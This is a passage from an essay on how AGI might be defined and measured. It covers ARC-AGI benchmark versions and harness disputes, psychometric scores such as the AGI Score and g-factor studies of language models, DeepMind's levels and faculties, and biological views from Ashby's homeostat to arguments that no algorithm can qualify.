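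People find this fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and an average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Programs did poorly for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of operations hand-written for the purpose. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that a later system, CompressARC, solved roughly 20 to 34% with no training beyond the puzzle it was solving. The comparison is rough, but these two systems are about as close as real ones come to Veteran and Novice.

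ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle. The winning contest entry that year scored 24%. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, as Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Large commercial models had already reached that range. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

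Some of this improvement may come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, though not how much the material helped.

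ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small video games in the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things, over several levels that build on one another. Of the games, 25 are public. The 110 private ones are harder and deliberately unlike them, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

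ARC Prize tries to measure efficiency directly through its scoring. For each level, it divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result, so a system that searches blindly scores almost nothing. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The human baseline is higher because it counts only players who finished the level. A system that scores 60% might therefore outperform the typical person but still fall well short of the human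 baseline.

### Whether to test the model or the whole system

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize gave the models a very plain harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize told the model in the system prompt that it was playing a game and should win, and carried the model's written reply over to the next turn.

The foundation kept the harness plain because a harness can be tailored to particular games. A team at Duke University had written one after studying a few public games. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The team had evidently built into the harness much of what the model needed for the first game, and this did not transfer to the second.

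In July, OpenAI found a different problem. The official harness deleted the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer, and it did so after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the oldest moves disappeared as well. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

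Chollet replied that harnesses made for the test, or containing knowledge about its format, were off limits, but that general settings open to every customer were fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both with its own standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the reasoning state. The table gives scores on private games.

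| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores on the standard harness come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models that month. Which model scored higher in November depends on the harness.

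Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. She also notes that in ARC Prize's data, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. But her headline goes too far, because the newer model was much better in either setting. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With its reasoning kept, GPT-5.6 Sol still got only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, which are easier.

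Chollet's 2019 paper nearly settles what the test should measure. The "intelligent system" in its formulas includes an internal state and a procedure for updating that state after each piece of feedback. A harness that deletes the model's thinking after every move removes part of that state, so it tests only part of the system. The human testers, by contrast, remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier.

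The same paper also explains why the Duke harness was unacceptable. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers, and his measure requires the second kind. If someone who has studied the games writes a strategy into the harness, that strategy is one of the system's priors and should lower its intelligence score. A general-purpose memory contains nothing about the games, so it should not lower the score. The test should therefore cover the whole system but count against it anything that someone added for the test. By this standard, the 99.9% is the better measure of Astra.

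ARC Prize has not quite accepted this. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation will report both scores from now on. The foundation keeps the standard harness because this treats all companies' models alike and because it believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The first reason is good for comparing models, but the second is harder to defend as part of a definition, because nobody has checked how well people play if they can keep only their notes from one move to the next.

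### A poor test or a moved bar

The foundation's paper had already defined beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency, averaged over all the private games, the first time a system encounters them. Astra exceeded that standard on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games.

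Still, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" and recalls saying at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It explains that the games have fixed rules and definite endings and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

The test may never have measured the idea very well, and critics said so long before Astra. The computer scientist Ben Recht called the original puzzles "so specific and weird" in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. José Hernández-Orallo suspected that they might test only whether a model can recognise images, and others noted that a program with enough computing power could generate many possible answers and pick the best. The third version addresses the last complaint by lowering the score for every wasted action.

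It does not solve a more basic problem. ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it counts a player's actions inside the game but not what the player learned before. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should assume a specific set of priors, close to those humans are born with, and that nobody should use it on systems that have more, as every large language model does by a wide margin. Human testers also bring a lifetime of experience, often including video games, but outsiders can't tell how many similar games a company's model practised on before the test. Novice would score 99.9% and Veteran might too, though the novelty of the private games makes it less likely that such a score came from Veteran.

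A system that is efficient in its actions can still be expensive to run. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. This difference should matter under Wang's definition, which is about coping with insufficient resources. Chollet treats the cost of computing as a separate kind of efficiency, which one may add to the formula or leave out.

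The other possible conclusion is that Astra did what the definition required and ARC Prize then raised the requirement. This view has some merit. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", and each version of the test concentrates on whatever current models still do badly, so a system could pass any number of versions and still face another. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Those are odd additions to a definition that compares machines with people, because the members of the public who set the human baseline at the San Francisco testing centre did not have to show either ability.

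But the foundation issued its warning before any model did well, and its definition of AGI was always wider than its test. Under that definition, an AGI must be able to learn every skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of that range, grid games that a person typically finishes or gives up on within ten minutes. The best models, with a memory that works, now learn these games at least as efficiently as people do. That is a large part of what Chollet asked for in 2019, and more than he expected from methods like the ones these models use. The result is much weaker evidence about skills that take people weeks or years to learn. Deskhand, the hypothetical office system that loses overnight whatever it learned during the day, could in principle score 100% on every one of these games and still be unable to learn a job.

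## Psychology: scoring machines on the abilities tested in people

One standard psychological test, in which people hear a short story and repeat it half an hour later, would quickly reveal Deskhand's forgetting. Psychologists have tested mental abilities for more than a century and have a more detailed list of them than computer scientists do. Some researchers have therefore proposed using such a list to define AGI, so that a machine qualifies if it does as well as a person on every ability. This replaces the vague word "general" with specific abilities that researchers can check, but psychologists designed and validated their tests for human beings.

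### One factor and many abilities

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in different subjects and found that they all correlated. Children who did well in classics tended to do well in mathematics and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in nearly every collection of mental tests. Spearman explained it by proposing that performance on every test depends on a single general ability, *g*, and an ability specific to that test.

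Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, looks for a few hidden variables that would account for the correlations. Suppose people take ten tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best single summary of the ten scores then accounts for 46% of the variation between people. In real samples, the general factor, or *g*, usually accounts for 40 to 50%, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). A correlation needs a group whose members differ, so nobody could discover *g* by testing one person. The factor describes how people vary, and psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

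The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory also covers the variation that *g* doesn't explain. It arranges abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which word went with which picture. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this structure in some form. The broad abilities correlate, but they can peak at different ages. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19 and short-term memory before 30, while accumulated knowledge typically peaks between 60 and 70.

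Some psychologists who worked on tests distinguished intelligence from what the tests measured. David Wechsler, who created one of the most widely used IQ tests for adults, defined intelligence as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. Robert Sternberg's definition includes adapting to one's surroundings, changing them and choosing better ones, and he has long argued that conventional tests miss much of this. For both, a test score is evidence of intelligence, roughly as a blood test is evidence of health. For people, the evidence is fairly good, since scores help predict how well someone will do at school and at work. It is much less clear what the same score shows about a machine.

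### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on CHC theory. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of companies' claims about language models. The paper defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score, and divides them into narrower abilities with sample tasks. A system that can do everything on the list has an AGI Score of 100% and counts as an AGI.

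The table shows one sample task for each ability and the points that two OpenAI models received, out of ten.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
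| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
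| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores form a jagged profile, a mix of very strong and very weak abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but nothing for mental rotation and other visual reasoning. Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One test is to ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

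Graders score the tasks by hand and can use whatever tests are best at the time. A company therefore gains less by training its model on one set of questions, but two graders may reach different totals. The definition leaves out physical skill and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They also leave out economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

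The "well-educated adult" is a higher standard than the phrase suggests. A score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a university degree. The sample tasks include an integral and a question about the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates would fail both. It isn't clear what an ordinary graduate would score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who set out a later Google DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

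The two zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The tasks test whether a system retains something it recently learned, such as a grocery list, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a new balance-sheet format that colleagues agreed on this week. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so it loses whatever it learns in a conversation unless another part of the system saves it. Developers compensate by giving the model a very long text to read each time, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They consider reading the long text a use of working memory, and doubt that it is enough for jobs that need weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that real long-term storage might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

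No published AGI Score for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in September Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the GPT-5 row as "the frontier-model scores". GPT-5's score of 57% is a poor guide to current models. The model got only two of the four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), and models have since become very good at such puzzles. In October 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, but the prediction can't be checked without a newer score.

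### What a missing ability should cost

A system that is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but can't store any memories has an AGI Score of 90%. Most people would take that score to mean the system is nearly an AGI, even though it couldn't learn a coworker's name. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves, describing it as a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but adding up points lets high scores on some abilities make up for a zero on another.

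Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, point for point. Other kinds of average are less forgiving. For scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 40. All three belong to one family, in which one raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root:

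M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p).

M(*p*) is the ordinary average when *p* = 1, tends to the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest score matters. Fourati averages M(*p*) over every *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds compares intelligence to a biological species, which has fuzzy boundaries but whose members share many traits because of mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry. Intelligence would likewise be a cluster of abilities, together with the mechanisms that keep them working under strain. For example, someone whose working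 memory suffers under stress may compensate with careful attention and existing knowledge.

On this view, abilities that support many others should count for more. Reynolds estimates each ability's importance mainly from how strongly it correlates with *g* in people. One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 7% to long-term memory storage and 6% to speed. This makes the original problem worse, because the system without memory would now score 93%.

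| System | Equal weights | Reynolds's example weights | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 30% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 64% | 24% |
| Perfect, but 0% for memory storage | 90% | 93% | 38% |
| Perfect, but 1% for memory storage | 90.1% | 93.1% | 56% |

The middle column and the last two rows come from applying the published weights and formulas. Fourati's figure for GPT-5 starts from a total of 58% instead of 57%, which makes little difference.

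The last two rows show a weakness in Fourati's measure. A true zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth. The result then depends heavily on how close to zero a weak ability is. If a grader decided that the system remembered one thing in a hundred, its score would rise by 18 percentage points, although users would notice little difference. Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on other hard tests, such as its 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, better than the ordinary average does. These percentages are on different scales, so the match means little.

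All three methods identify the same systems as AGI, because each gives 100% only to a system with full marks in everything. They differ in how close they rate other systems to AGI. That closeness probably has no single correct measure, since it depends on how hard the missing ability is to add and what people want the system to do in the meantime.

Reynolds also proposes testing whether abilities last, which is more useful than the new weights. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, an evaluator who tests only today would report 70%. Reynolds would measure whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same after delays and under changed conditions, whether the system still knows what it learned in an earlier session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. The measure of the pattern needs some repair because it uses a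 correlation, so a system whose scores all fell by half would count as perfectly stable. The test of lasting learning would detect the problem that the 90% obscures.

A mind that cannot form new memories may still have general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Judged by the test, he had kept his intelligence and lost something else. Wechsler's definition requires dealing effectively with one's environment, so by that definition he had lost part of his intelligence.

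### Does the same test measure the same thing?

In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence in both people and machines as the greatest capacity to reach new goals. They distinguish it from achievement, which is what someone has learned through instruction and practice. A psychologist can learn something about a child's intelligence from a vocabulary test because children of the same age in the same country have had roughly similar chances to learn words. The test is much less informative about a machine trained on a large part of the internet. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence at the time supported artificial achievement or expertise more than artificial intelligence. François Chollet similarly complains that developers can "buy" skill with data.

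They also suggested that AGI could be defined like *g* in people, as whatever the performances of different systems have in common. Researchers who looked for such a factor in language models found a strong one. In Ilić and Gignac's sample of 591 models, one factor accounted for 66% of the variation, well above the usual figure for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks, two of them in mathematics.

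Ilić and Gignac warn that their tests were more alike than those in a good IQ battery, which may have inflated the figure. It therefore doesn't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence because they would expect a true AGI to show its ability on both spatial and verbal tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* similarly concludes from its 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure the same underlying thing.

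The large differences in size and training among the models in these samples are also likely to produce a strong factor, because larger models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged four to eighteen together, their scores would correlate very strongly because older children do better on every test. That correlation would not show that these children had more general minds than a class of ten-year-olds.

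Models can also have very uneven abilities despite a strong general factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model scores zero on an ability, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and factor analysis would miss the ability. The factor shows that models good at one tested skill tend to be good at the others, but it doesn't show that any model has the full range of abilities.

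Psychologists can use short tests on people partly because they can assume many abilities without testing them. Someone who solves calculus problems will almost certainly remember tomorrow that they took the test. The same inference would have been wrong for GPT-5. The AGI Score handles this problem fairly well by testing each ability separately, including some that any healthy adult has. But CHC theory comes from studying how people differ from one another, so it may leave out abilities that nobody thought to test because everyone has them.

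The tests could mislead even when a machine passes them all. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) discuss the "ascription fallacy", which is to conclude from human-level results that a machine works as a human mind does. Their example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its creators see it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one well-known decision task, without training them on it. Some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Centaur's good predictions are therefore weak evidence that it reaches its decisions as people do.

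Someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do the tasks on the list doesn't need it to work like a brain. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that humans have. This stronger claim matters in practice because a person's underlying ability is the reason to expect success on tasks that weren't in the test. For a machine, an evaluator would have to establish that link separately, by checking whether its scores predict how well it does on other tasks.

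### Levels of performance and breadth

Two years before the AGI Score, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed grading systems against people without relying on a theory of human abilities. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues presented this framework, Levels of AGI, in 2023. They examined nine earlier definitions and derived six principles for a good one, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in a summary of their work. A definition should:

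- judge what a system can do, whatever the process by which it does it
- consider both how many things the system can do and how well it does them
- cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills
- ask what the system could do, even if nobody has put it to work
- use tasks that matter in real life ("ecological validity")
- describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

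The fourth principle follows Herbert Simon's distinction between what machines can do and what employers use them for. A system could be an AGI, for example, even if using it were illegal.

The framework sorts systems by breadth, as narrow or general, and by performance. The examples are from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | – |
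| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

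Morris and her colleagues classed the best language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and said they would reach the next level once they performed well enough on a broader set of tasks. VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind* quotes the passage. They also noted that a system could be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice if most users didn't know how to write instructions that got the best results from it.

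Levels let people agree that a system has improved without agreeing on whether it is AGI. But the framework is precise only about performance. A general system must reach the given percentile on "most" tasks, and someone still has to choose the tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticises the two-way choice between narrow and general and proposes five levels of breadth, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

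The "Competent" level compares a system with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, these are people fluent in English. A Competent AGI would have to match the median skilled person at most cognitive tasks, from translating contracts to diagnosing rashes, which no human can do. Deskhand matches the median adult on 96% of its tasks but specialists on only 30%, so it would remain an Emerging AGI. It would also struggle with the metacognitive tasks because it can't keep a new skill overnight.

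### Ten faculties and no total

In March 2026 Google DeepMind added a way of measuring progress that is much closer to psychology. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Shane Legg, listed ten faculties based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

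The AGI Score also has ten parts, but the two lists differ in ways that would affect a machine's result. Speed is worth 10% of the AGI Score, whereas the DeepMind researchers would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Their generation category includes the ability to control a body or a robot, an ability the AGI Score leaves out. Both groups started from research on the human mind, but that research evidently leaves much room for choice.

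The evaluation has three stages. First, the system takes a broad set of tests that evaluators have kept private, so it can't have trained on the answers. Then a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, rather than a single total that could hide a zero. The comparison group is easier to outperform than the one used in 2023, which consisted of people skilled at each task.

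Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations. Most people also have significant weaknesses by that standard, because half the sample is below the median on each faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If scores follow the usual bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, the share would be one in eleven. A machine that beat the median on all ten would therefore have a more even profile than nearly everyone it was compared with. The researchers do not say that this would make it an AGI. They would want further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

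The profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not yet exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the company's contest, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the company saw the largest gaps.

The new framework also treats memory differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and ask only how well it keeps track of information over time. They acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures its searching and not its memory, so they would decide for each test which tools to allow and give the human participants the same ones. But they don't require a system to store what it learns in its weights. A model that saved good notes every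 evening and read them every morning might therefore beat the median person on memory under this framework, while a strict grader of the AGI Score could call the notes a contortion and give the model zero for storage.

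## Biology and the philosophy of life: intelligence as staying alive

In most of the definitions so far, the goal comes from outside the system, as a reward, a game to win or a list of tasks. Some biologists and philosophers instead define intelligence as what a living thing does to stay alive, so its goals come from its own needs. Supporters of this view disagree about whether a machine could ever be intelligent in this sense. One of the earliest supporters, a British psychiatrist, thought machines could at least adapt as animals do, and built one to demonstrate it.

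### A machine that changes its own settings

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) set out to explain how a brain could be a mechanism and still learn. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, such as its temperature, within the limits its body can stand. The concentration of glucose in human blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. If it falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the person also gets hungry.

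Ashby applied the same definition to learned behaviour. A kitten that first sees a fire may walk into it or stalk it as if it were a mouse. An experienced cat sits where its skin stays comfortably warm, and moves when the fire flares up or dies down.

His machine, the homeostat, dates from 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' angles played the part of essential variables. It worked as follows:

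1. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre. This current pushed the other units' magnets.
2. The settings of the connections determined the strength and direction of each push. With some settings, a disturbed magnet returned to the centre. With others, the magnets moved away from it faster and faster.
3. When a magnet had turned about 45 degrees, a relay moved a rotary switch, which replaced that unit's settings with others based on a table of random numbers.
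4. If the new settings also failed, the switch moved on again. If they worked, the magnet returned to the centre and the settings stayed.

The four switches had 25 positions each, which made 390,625 combinations. In one experiment, Ashby reversed a connection in one unit, so that its corrections made every error worse. The first new setting restored stability. After a second reversal, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he hadn't thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that worked with the fibre in place and became unstable when he removed it.

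An ordinary autopilot connected backwards would roll the aircraft over. A homeostat connected the same way would start to roll it too, but would then change its own settings until the aircraft flew level, provided there was enough height to recover. Di Paolo (2006) describes this arrangement as a double feedback, with one loop between behaviour and surroundings and another from the essential variables to the settings that produce the behaviour.

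Ashby thought that even very simple living things learn this way. *Stentor* is a single-celled animal that lives in a tube. When the biologist Herbert Jennings directed a stream of coloured grains at one, it first carried on as normal, then bent aside, briefly reversed the current of water around it, shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away.

This kind of search can be slow because the settings don't get progressively better. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle used a simulated robot and found that adding units lengthened the search. A more basic objection is that the homeostat had no needs. Ashby chose 45 degrees as the limit, and the machine would have been no worse off with its magnets stuck at 60 degrees.

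### Systems that make themselves

A cell has limits that nobody chose for it. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, or self-making, for a system that continually produces its own parts. A cell's enzymes make the materials of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. If either fails for long, the cell falls apart. The homeostat was not autopoietic because it did not make the magnets it kept centred, and a car factory is not autopoietic because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

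Varela later helped found the enactive approach, which treats a mind as a living being's activity of making sense of its surroundings. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this into requirements for machines in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). First, the system must produce and maintain its own identity, as a cell does. Second, it must regulate how it interacts with its surroundings according to what lets it continue existing. They argued that giving a robot a body and sensors is not enough, because success and failure would still have meaning only for the designer.

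In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) likewise think that self-making alone doesn't produce goals. An organism must also control its own boundary and choose among possible actions according to what is good or bad for it. They attribute this ability to all living things, including bacteria, and say it requires neither awareness nor a nervous system.

### The argument that no algorithm can qualify

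Roli and colleagues use this account of organisms to argue that AGI is impossible for any program on an ordinary computer. Their argument depends on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step offers a way up, and a locked door prevents entry. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it there, although nobody made the cork for that purpose. In outline, the argument is:

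1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things in pursuit of its own goals.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a thing in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only combine, and draw conclusions from, the categories that its program and training supply.
4. So an algorithm can't find a truly new use.
5. Only a system that maintains itself has needs, and only a system with needs has goals of its own. Algorithms don't maintain themselves.
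6. So no algorithm can be an AGI, even if it controls a robot.

Their main example is a car's engine block, which can also serve as a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it will open a coconut. A robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. Roli and colleagues ask how the robot would know that this matters and that being able to push the block to the left does not. The solution may take several such discoveries, and nothing along the way would show the robot that it was getting closer.

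The step from the second premise to the fourth is the weakest. A program can find a use for an object without a list of uses, just as a chess program can find a move that nobody listed. With a good model of weight, hardness and force, it could work out that a steel corner will break a coconut shell. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce this, but they don't count the use as new, because it was implicit in what the program already had. By that standard, people may never find a new use either. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block already knows that hard, sharp things break shells, or finds out by trying. The argument needs evidence that people do something more, but Roli and colleagues mostly offer descriptions of insight, such as Andrew Wiles's comparison of proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around one dark room after another until he found each light switch.

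They also write that an AI's output depends entirely on its input and not on the history of its internal organisation. The forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* contains the objection that a language model has plenty of such history, in its weights and in the long text it is working from. This is a good reply about memory, but it doesn't address the fifth premise, because a model's weights don't repair the computer or obtain electricity for it.

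That premise is harder to attack because it is close to a definition of "goals of its own". *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. But the premise supports less than Roli and colleagues infer from it. They consider fears of AGI greatly exaggerated, since no present kind of machine will want to replace us, or want anything. Ashby had described an automatic anti-aircraft gun that uses radar to compare its shell bursts with the target's position and corrects its aim. Nobody could tell it from a gun with a human crew by its behaviour, and its lack of wants would not make the pilot it fires at any safer.

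### Machines with something at stake

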